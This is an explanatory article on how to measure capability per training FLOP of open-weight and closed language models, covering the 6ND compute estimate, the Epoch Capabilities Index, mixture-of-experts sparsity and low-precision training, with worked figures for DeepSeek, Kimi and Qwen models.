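# Capability per training FLOP of open-weight and closed language models

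## What capability per training FLOP means and how it is counted

Capability per training FLOP measures how efficiently a developer uses computation to produce a capable language model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number used to train a model. For a large model that total exceeds 10^24, or a trillion trillion. The measure is used mostly to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (though the developer may keep the data and code private), with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or interface. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and their training compute. Most of the leading open-weight models come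 from Chinese laboratories and appear to have reached this level with a fraction of the training compute used for closed models.

The claim that brought this to wide attention came from one of those laboratories, DeepSeek, in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the cost of training its new open-weight model as $5.576 million and described the model's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison rested on DeepSeek's own evaluations, in which V3 trailed both rivals on English factual questions and scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering tasks. Other writers began to compare the training cost with figures for closed models. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of the GPT and DeepSeek families, puts $5–6 million next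 to roughly $100 million for GPT-4o in a single sentence. Dividing one by the other suggests that DeepSeek was about eighteen times as efficient. But the sentence does not specify what the $100 million covers, and dollars are only one of three units in which people measure a training run.

### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

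*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out what is still the standard estimate of training compute. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is multiplied by an incoming value and the product is added to a running sum, which takes two operations per token. The backward pass, which computes how to change the model to reduce its error, takes about four operations per parameter per token. It uses each parameter in two multiply-and-add steps, one to find how the parameter itself should change and one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, which is known as the 6ND rule.

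The 6ND rule omits some of the work done in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. This work uses no parameters and grows with the context, the length of text the model processes at once. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this work to the parameter work is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token). For a model 3,584 numbers wide, a context of 1,024 tokens adds about 2 per cent. A context of 128,000 tokens would add about three times the parameter work, making 6ND badly wrong. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the simple estimate of 2N for forward-pass compute similarly holds when the model is large, or when context and vocabulary are small.

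The error in the 6ND estimate is modest for ordinary pre-training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the individual operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimated compute for thousands of models, reported that the constant usually falls between 5 and 8 and used 6. An uncertainty of about a third is tolerable when the disputed differences are factors of five or ten.

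A more serious mistake is to use the wrong N. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. A parameter that a token never meets does no multiplication for that token, so N in the rule has to be the active count. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) takes the same approach, with training compute proportional to active parameters times training steps. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

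6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using a constant of 5 or 8 instead of 6 would give 2.7 × 10^24 or 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead of the active count would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high. That is close to Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, so the error would erase nearly all of the apparent saving in compute.

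### One training run in three units

DeepSeek-AI reported the run's size in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and its cost in dollars. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and pre-training took a little under two months. The 6ND figure in the table covers only pre-training because the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to that stage.

| Stage | Training compute (6ND) | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
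|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | – | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | – | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | – | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In the context extension stage, DeepSeek lengthened the model's context to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The 6ND rule is least accurate for this stage, but the stage took only 4 per cent of the hours, so leaving it out has little effect on the estimate.

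Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires knowing how fast the chips worked. Wang and colleagues calculate training time as total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves, with an allowance for restarts and debugging. For V3, dividing total FLOP by GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. To convert GPU-hours to dollars, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800. At $4 an hour, the same computation would cost $11.2 million.

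A saving in one unit may not be a saving in another. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as DeepSeek did for much of its arithmetic, lets a chip perform more operations per second. This reduces the chip-hours and the cost but not the FLOP count. An MoE design requires fewer FLOP than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) of the same total size, but its chips must exchange more data. The chip-hours fall in proportion only if engineers can keep the chips computing during the exchange, and DeepSeek put much of its engineering effort into this problem.

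Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to a developer's skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates the amount of compute a dollar buys from algorithmic efficiency, the amount of compute needed for a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have made each operation 11 times cheaper over the same period. Together, these gains would reduce the dollar cost by a factor of nearly 500, but only the factor of 44 reflects changes in how people train models. Comparing two developers in dollars also mixes in differences in chip prices, rental contracts and electricity costs, so FLOP is the right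 unit for comparing how much capability they get from the same amount of computation.

DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million excludes prior research and trial runs (ablations) on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is a rental price multiplied by GPU-hours. Post-training appears to take little compute, at 5,000 GPU-hours, partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series of models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the cost table does not include training the stronger model.

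At that rental price, $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run with the recipe in hand, but it is far too low as an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to arrive at V3. Nobody outside the company can say by how much. The 6ND figure omits the same development work because it also describes one successful run. Wang and colleagues counted only the final run of each released model because developers often do not disclose repeated experiments and ablation runs. A fair comparison can include or exclude the research, as long as it treats both sides the same way. Comparing DeepSeek's final run with a rival's whole development budget would produce a large ratio even if the two companies were equally efficient.

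### Scoring capability

Capability is harder to measure than training compute. Most published claims about it rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored as a percentage, and any single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. On an easy test, strong models all score near 100 per cent, so comparing their training compute would make whichever model used less compute look more efficient than it is.

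The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. In the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

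When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope governs how quickly the score rises around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so moving from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on the first and about 13 on the second. A gain of ten percentage points can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress on different tests. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. It does not use information about training compute, release date or developer; if it did, any link between ECI and FLOP could be an artefact of the method.

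Dividing a model's ECI by its training compute gives a meaningless result, because the ECI scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the formula's fit to the data unchanged. Stretching the whole scale also leaves the fit unchanged, provided the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves.

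Dividing a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by its training FLOP gives a ratio that depends on the index's arbitrary zero point. For example, Epoch AI's table of models lists two models from the summer of 2025: Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B (the July version), with an ECI of 145.8 and an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-5, with an ECI of 150 and a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3 therefore has about 13 times as many points per FLOP as GPT-5. Subtracting the same number from every score would not change how well the index fits the benchmarks, but it would change this ratio. Subtracting 140 lowers the ratio to about 8, and subtracting 145 lowers it to about 2. Subtracting 148 makes Qwen3's points per FLOP negative.

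Ordinary benchmark percentages have a zero, but the ratio of two scores is still a poor measure of relative ability. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets 4. The essay also doubts that equal steps on the ECI are equal steps in ability, since the modelling assumptions determine the spacing. Epoch regards the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the score.

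### The compute factor

One measure of efficiency, the compute factor, avoids this dispute. It is how many times less training compute one developer or method needs than another to reach the same level of capability. The comparison requires only that the two models be equally capable. Shifting, stretching or bending the capability scale doesn't affect it, because two models with equal scores will still have equal scores. FLOP has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one run used eight times as many operations as another.

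Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is the ratio of the compute needed with 2012 methods to the compute needed with 2019 methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applies the same idea, as the "compute-equivalent gain", to improvements that developers add after training. The method is to find cases where a smaller model with the improvement beats a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. Where possible, the two models should differ only in size, data and the improvement.

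*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the most careful definition. If training with an old method A at compute C reaches a certain performance, and a new method A′ reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C), then the gain is f(C). Writing the gain as a function of C allows the new method to help more at large scale than at small. A factor of three measured at 10^21 FLOP may be two or ten at 10^25, and telling which requires evidence at the larger scale.

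Compute factors are less precise when they compare models from different companies, because the models differ in architecture, data, number formats and post-training all at once. The ratio reflects the combined effect of these differences. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that its estimates cannot account for differences in training data, and that developers often do not publish the details needed to improve them. Distillation adds another difficulty, because some of the compute behind a distilled model was used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models when they estimated efficiency gains.

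One can also compare how much capability developers get from the same compute. In the classic case, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They used over four times as many tokens, and Chinchilla performed better on a large range of tasks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise defines a developer's special efficiency as higher performance from the same amount of compute. This is a legitimate way to rank developers, but it measures the difference in points of capability, which one must convert into FLOP to find how much compute a developer saves.

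### Same score or same date

In practice two models seldom match in both capability and release date, so most comparisons have to give up one or the other.

The first comparison is between models with the same score. In Epoch AI's table, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ECI of 142.2 on 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, has 142.0 on an estimated 3.3 × 10^25, about eight times as much compute. Each score has an uncertainty interval about nine points wide. R1 also came out three months later, and methods improve across the whole field. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, ran at about a factor of six a year. At that pace, three months account for a factor of about 1.6, which would leave a factor of roughly five for DeepSeek itself. Their full range runs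 from no progress to a factor of 50 a year, and at the top of it DeepSeek's own factor would be only about three.

Comparing models released at about the same time avoids the calendar problem, because both developers could use the same published research and similar chips. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 came out within two weeks of each other. If Epoch's guess about GPT-5 is right, Qwen3 used about one-fourteenth as much compute, but it also scored 4.2 points lower. Part of the fourteenfold difference went toward GPT-5's higher score, so the ratio can't be used directly as a compute factor. Removing that part requires knowing how much compute it takes to gain a point of capability.

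Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how much training compute a given difference in score corresponds to, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the recipe stays the same and only the scale changes. The estimates differ between generations. On the scale in their paper, which differs from the published ECI, OpenAI's o3 scores 0.29 units above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 4 in training compute based on the LLaMA 2 models, and about 11 based on LLaMA 3.1. Because the conversion rate is so uncertain, comparing models with the same score seems safer to me where such pairs exist, even with the correction for dates.

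The lag between open and closed models can also be measured both ways. Epoch AI finds that open models reach the same score four months later and, on the same date, score an average of 8 ECI points lower. Neither figure accounts for training compute, which is hard to add for the newest models. Epoch's table has a training compute estimate for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, but none for the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compute factors between open and closed developers therefore have to come from older pairs of models, and even then the closed model's compute is usually an outsider's estimate.

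## How mixture-of-experts models save training compute

The mixture-of-experts design may explain how open developers manage with less training compute, since DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B all use it. It lets a developer add parameters while adding almost no arithmetic per token, but the gain in capability is far smaller than you would expect from the parameter counts.

### One layer, step by step

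Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (61 in DeepSeek-V3). Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer leaves attention unchanged but replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token.

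V3 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, and DeepSeek-AI gives the equations. Every expert has a learned vector e of the same length as the token's vector u. The router multiplies the two number by number, adds up the products, and applies the sigmoid function to turn the result into an affinity between 0 and 1:

affinity of expert i = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest affinities. The other 248 do no work for this token. Dividing each of the eight affinities by their sum gives weights, known as gates, that add up to 1. The layer then runs the eight experts and combines their outputs:

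output = u + shared expert(u) + sum of gateᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

Suppose a layer had only four experts, with affinities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and kept the top two. The gates would be 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the third and fourth experts would contribute nothing.

The shared expert in the formula processes every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek models, shared experts capture general patterns, while the routed experts vary with the input. In a model like V3, the router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) is therefore misleading when it describes them as specialised smaller models, "one for maths, one for coding".

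DeepSeek uses smaller and more numerous experts than earlier designs. A layer that selects 2 of 8 experts for each token has 28 possible combinations, while one that selects 8 of 256 has about 410 trillion. Because each expert is smaller, the layer can process different tokens in many more ways with the same amount of computation.

### Keeping the experts busy

The equations so far don't require the router to use all its experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, which can lead the router to send it still more, until a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the rest are barely used. DeepSeek-AI calls this routing collapse. Milder imbalance also wastes time when the experts sit on different chips, because the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If one chip receives twice the average number of tokens, the others are idle for about half of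 that step.

Google's *ST-MoE* (2022) describes the older remedies. One is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that penalises uneven use of experts. Another is a cap on how many tokens each expert may process, set by multiplying its share under an even split by a "capacity factor". With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert processes at most 80 tokens. Tokens over the cap skip that expert.

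A strong auxiliary loss pulls the model away from its main task of predicting text. For V3, DeepSeek relied mostly on a different method, which adds a bias to each expert's affinity when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underloaded ones. In the example with four experts, a bias of −0.15 on the second would reduce its selection score from 0.6 to 0.45, and the third, at 0.5, would take its place. The third expert's gate would then be 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, because the gates still use the original affinities. DeepSeek kept a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, and reports that V3 dropped no tokens in training.

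Methods for routing tokens and balancing load across experts are still changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias method but replaces the sigmoid with another function. It also replaces the ordinary dense networks in V3's first few layers with MoE layers that have no learned router. In these layers, a fixed rule assigns each token to experts by its vocabulary ID. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, sets the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, so it needs no step size for the bias. *ID Balancing* (2026) uses techniques from control engineering to stabilise the load in extremely sparse models.

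### Why compute and memory part ways

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the dimensions needed to calculate how the model's parameters are distributed. Each token's vector has 7,168 numbers, and each expert has an internal width of 2,048. An expert consists of three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices, so it has about 44 million parameters. K2 has 60 MoE layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. In each of these layers, a token uses eight routed experts plus the shared one.

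| | Experts in one layer | Parameters in one layer | Parameters in 60 layers | Training FLOP per token in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 385 | 17.0 billion | 1,017 billion | – |
| Used for one token | 9 | 0.40 billion | 23.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| If every expert ran | 385 | 17.0 billion | 1,017 billion | 102 billion |

The last column applies the 6ND rule to one token. Running every expert would take 43 times as much arithmetic in these layers. Over the whole model the ratio is about 32 (1.04 trillion total parameters to 32.6 billion active), because attention and the other shared parts run for every token. The router scores all 384 experts, but each score needs only one vector, so the router has 2.8 million parameters a layer, less than 1 per cent of what the selected experts use.

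Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 128 more experts in each mixture-of-experts layer than DeepSeek-V3. These extra experts hold about 338 billion parameters in total, but each token still passes through only eight routed experts per layer, so the extra experts add computation only in the router.

Activating only a few experts per token saves compute but not memory. Neighbouring tokens use different experts, and a training batch contains so many tokens that practically every expert is in use at every step. At two bytes each, K2's parameters take up 2.1 trillion bytes, compared with 65 billion for the active ones. Training also requires storing a gradient and the optimizer's running statistics for every parameter, including those that most tokens don't use. A developer who is short of chip memory may therefore be unable to train an MoE model even if it needs few FLOP. SK Telecom chose its model's size,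 519 billion parameters with 33 billion active, to maximise knowledge capacity within its hardware constraints, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

### How large the saving is

Moonshot's experiments suggest that K2's compute factor is much smaller than 32, its ratio of total to active parameters. The two would be equal only if K2 performed as well as a dense model with a trillion parameters trained on the same data.

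Moonshot defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. It trained a series of small models with eight active experts and one shared expert, varying the total to give sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. Training budgets ranged from roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. At a fixed number of active parameters, models with more experts always had lower loss, which measures error in predicting the next token. Moonshot then compared how much compute each setting needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5.

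| Sparsity compared with 48 | FLOP needed, relative to sparsity 48 | FLOP saved by moving to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 times | 41% |
| 16 | 1.39 times | 28% |
| 32 | 1.15 times | 13% |

These are compute factors in the strict sense, because the models share a recipe and reach the same loss. A simple power law, fitted here to the three published ratios, comes within about 2 per cent of each of them:

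FLOP needed ∝ sparsity^(−0.29)

Doubling the total number of experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed saves about 18 per cent of training compute. This is worthwhile on a run costing millions of dollars, but each doubling also nearly doubles the memory the model needs. One likely reason the saving is modest is that each expert processes less text as the number of experts grows. At sparsity 48, if tokens are spread evenly, each expert processes one forty-eighth of them, or about 320 billion of the 15.5 trillion in K2's pre-training.

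The experiments compare MoE models only with one another, so they don't directly measure how much compute the design saves over a dense model. Extending the power law down to a sparsity of 1, where every expert is active, would give K2 a saving of about a factor of three. This is a rough guess that could easily be too low, because the lowest sparsity tested was 8 and the first few doublings of sparsity may well save more than the later ones. Even so, three is far below 32. Three times K2's compute would train a dense model of about 100 billion parameters on the same number of tokens.

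The factor may also not hold at K2's scale, because K2's pre-training used about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest budgets in the sparsity study. A loss of 1.5 on held-out text is only an indirect guide to performance on reasoning or software tasks.

Expert size, like sparsity, affects the factor. Tian and colleagues studied it in 2025, and SK Telecom used their scaling laws to design A.X K1. The theoretically best design assumes that load is perfectly balanced across experts, which it is not in a real run. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, Tian and colleagues observed that when load is uneven, somewhat fewer and larger experts can be more efficient and train more stably.

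*LatentMoE* (2026) explores compressing each token's vector before sending it to the routed experts. This makes each expert smaller, and the model uses the saving to include more experts. In tests on a model with 16 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, fourfold compression clearly reduced quality when the number of experts stayed the same, but quality recovered when the number of experts also rose fourfold. Among the ratios tested, quality held up to a compression ratio of 4.

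Finished models are much weaker evidence than such experiments, because too many things change between releases. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V3. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks. But V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, which offsets most of the compute saved per token. It also has a different attention mechanism and optimizer.

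### How sparse released models are

Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, released in late 2023, activated more than a quarter of its parameters for each token. The later open-weight models in the table activate a much smaller share. The K2-Horizon figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), and that model family is separate from Moonshot's Kimi K2. The Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

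| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Routed experts used | Sparsity by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 4 | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 8 of 256 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 8 of 384 | 48 |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 16 | – | – |
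| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 6 of 384 | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 16 of 896 | 56 |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 | – | – |

The ratio of total to active parameters rose about eightfold between Mixtral and Kimi K2. Since then the highest ratio has barely changed, and several newer models are well below it. Kimi K3 activates a smaller fraction of its experts than K2 but a larger fraction of its parameters, because Moonshot used a version of LatentMoE that halves the dimension of each token's vector before it reaches the routed experts. This makes each routed expert smaller than a full-width expert would be, so attention and the other parts that always run make up a larger share of the active parameters.

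A sparser model can still use more compute per token. K3 is sparser than K2, but its 104 billion active parameters are more than three times K2's. Moonshot claims that K3's changes together improve scaling efficiency 2.5-fold over K2. Moving from a sparsity of 48 to 56 would account for only about 5 per cent on the K2 curve, so most of the claimed gain would have to come from the other changes.

### What the design costs

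When experts sit on different chips, a token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its selected experts, and the results have to return. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. It found that computing and communicating took about the same amount of time, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time not computing.

DeepSeek hid nearly all of the communication time by scheduling chips to compute on one batch of tokens while another was in transit. Links within a node carried 160 gigabytes a second and links between nodes only 50, so DeepSeek also restricted the router to sending each token to at most four nodes. A token crosses the slow network once per node, then moves over the fast links to the experts there. With this arrangement, V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token, rather than eight, with the same communication overhead.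 The drawbacks were a limit on the router's choice of experts and a good deal of custom engineering, including reserving 20 processing units on each chip for moving data.

*DeepSeek-V4* puts the trade-off into a formula. Write h for the length of the token's vector and d for the internal width of an expert. Processing one token in one expert takes 6hd operations, and moving the data takes 3h bytes, because each number goes out in one byte and returns in two. The ratio is:

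6hd / 3h = 2d operations per byte

V4-Pro's experts have a width d of 3,072, so each byte moved supports 6,144 operations. The ratio depends only on the expert's width because the vector length cancels out, so halving the width halves the computation available to hide each byte of traffic. At K2's width of 2,048, the ratio would be 4,096 with the same number formats. This limits how finely developers can split experts, even when a scaling law predicts that a finer split would be better. V4 drops V3's limit on the number of nodes, which was possible only after DeepSeek redesigned how the work is divided among the chips.

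Traffic also depends on the number of experts selected for each token. A conventional MoE sends the full vector to every selected expert, so traffic grows in proportion to their number, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. K3 avoids this growth by compressing the vector, so that each routed expert receives 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. K3 therefore sends 57,344 numbers per token to sixteen experts, the same total that K2 sends to eight.

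The effort needed to keep training stable is harder to quantify. Moonshot's announcement of K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes routing and optimization as "first-order challenges" at this level of sparsity and lists several new components to keep training stable. The choice of experts is also sensitive to rounding, so DeepSeek kept V3's routers in higher precision while moving most other arithmetic to 8 bits. These problems appear manageable, at least for laboratories with strong engineering teams. DeepSeek reports no irrecoverable jumps in loss during V3's training, and Moonshot reports no jumps at all during K2's.

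These overheads all increase chip-hours but not FLOP. Going from V3's sparsity to K2's cuts FLOP by 13 per cent on Moonshot's curve. If the extra communication and imbalance also slowed the chips by 13 per cent, the run would take as long and cost as much as before. Moonshot got a still lower loss at a sparsity of 64 in its experiments, but chose 48 for K2 because higher sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex.

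### Whether closed models use it too

The mixture-of-experts design did not originate with open-weight models. *ST-MoE* traces the routing layer to 2017 work by Shazeer and colleagues, and the *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* notes that Google used the design for machine translation in GShard in 2020, several years before V3. Google has also said that Gemini 1.5, a closed model from 2024, uses the design. OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, so it has the expertise, but this doesn't establish whether GPT-5 uses the design.

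If open-weight and closed models both use MoE, the design can explain a compute gap between them only through differences in sparsity. After a correction for release dates, R1, which has the same architecture as V3, needed about a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated compute for the same ECI score. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet were an MoE model with a sparsity of 8, compared with R1's 32, the difference in sparsity would account for a factor of about 1.5 on Moonshot's curve, leaving more than a factor of three unexplained. If Claude were dense, MoE might account for considerably more of the gap, but Anthropic does not publish the parameter counts needed to check.

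Estimates of the sparsity of closed American models, including some from investment banks, are weak evidence. An outsider who estimates a model's parameter count from its price or speed has to guess which chips it runs on, how many users are served at once and the profit margin, and different guesses give very different counts.

An outsider who mistakes a closed mixture-of-experts model for a dense one counts all its parameters as active. This inflates the estimate of its training compute and makes open developers look more efficient than they are compared with closed ones.

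## What low-precision training saves, and what it does not

DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit arithmetic reduces the time, energy and money each operation takes, but not the number of operations, so it can't explain why the model needed so few FLOP. Shorter numbers also add rounding error, which can slightly lower the capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. They can improve capability indirectly, because a developer with a fixed number of chips and weeks can run more operations.

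### How short numbers work

A floating-point number is stored in binary scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits set how precise it is. The table shows peak speeds relative to BF16, the usual 16-bit format, on two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The speeds come from Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

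| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps from 1 to 2 | Speed on GB200 | Speed on GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A chip multiplies two mantissas much as people do long multiplication, combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. This takes 8 × 8 = 64 small steps in BF16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4, counting the leading 1 that the formats leave implicit. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are therefore much smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move. Speed rises by a smaller factor than the number of steps falls, because the chip still has to handle exponents and add up the products in a longer format.

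The drawback is limited range. An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these. To fit real data into the format, software divides a group of values by a shared scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 6, rounds the results, and multiplies by the scale to decode them. Take the values 0.4, 1.1, 2.2 and 24. The scale is 4, the scaled values round to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 6, and the decoded values are 0, 2, 2 and 24. The outlier, 24, makes the scale too coarse for the other three values. In a group without it, they would have been decoded as 0.37, 1.1 and 2.2. Much of the work on low-precision training consists of preventing outliers from causing such errors.

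### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

Each linear layer (a multiplication by a matrix of parameters) needs three matrix multiplications in training, one on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. DeepSeek-AI ran all three in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed.

DeepSeek limited the effect of outliers by giving each group of 128 activations (the intermediate values computed for a token) and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. Earlier FP8 recipes had used a format with more exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits for the backward pass. With such small groups, DeepSeek didn't need the extra range, so it used the more precise E4M3 format throughout.

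Summation also lost precision. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when the inputs are FP8. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2 per cent. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the partial total into 32-bit registers after every 128 products and continued the sum there.

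The model's embedding and output layers, routers, normalisation and attention stayed in BF16 or 32-bit precision. The optimizer also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Near 1, neighbouring FP8 values are an eighth apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.001 made directly to an FP8 weight. In the master copy, such updates add up until they are large enough to change the FP8 weight.

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two smaller MoE models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion total parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. This is good evidence that careful FP8 training loses little capability per FLOP at those sizes. V3 is about three times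 as large as the bigger test model and trained on sixteen times as many tokens, and DeepSeek reports no BF16 version of it.

Whether low-precision training works depends on the details of the recipe. When DeepSeek scaled the activation gradients in 128 × 128 blocks, as it did the weights, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that these gradients vary so much between tokens that a block of them can't share one scale.

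### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia used the same approach at 4-bit precision. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a format in which every 16 values share an 8-bit scale, and compared it with an FP8 version of the same model. The run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3.

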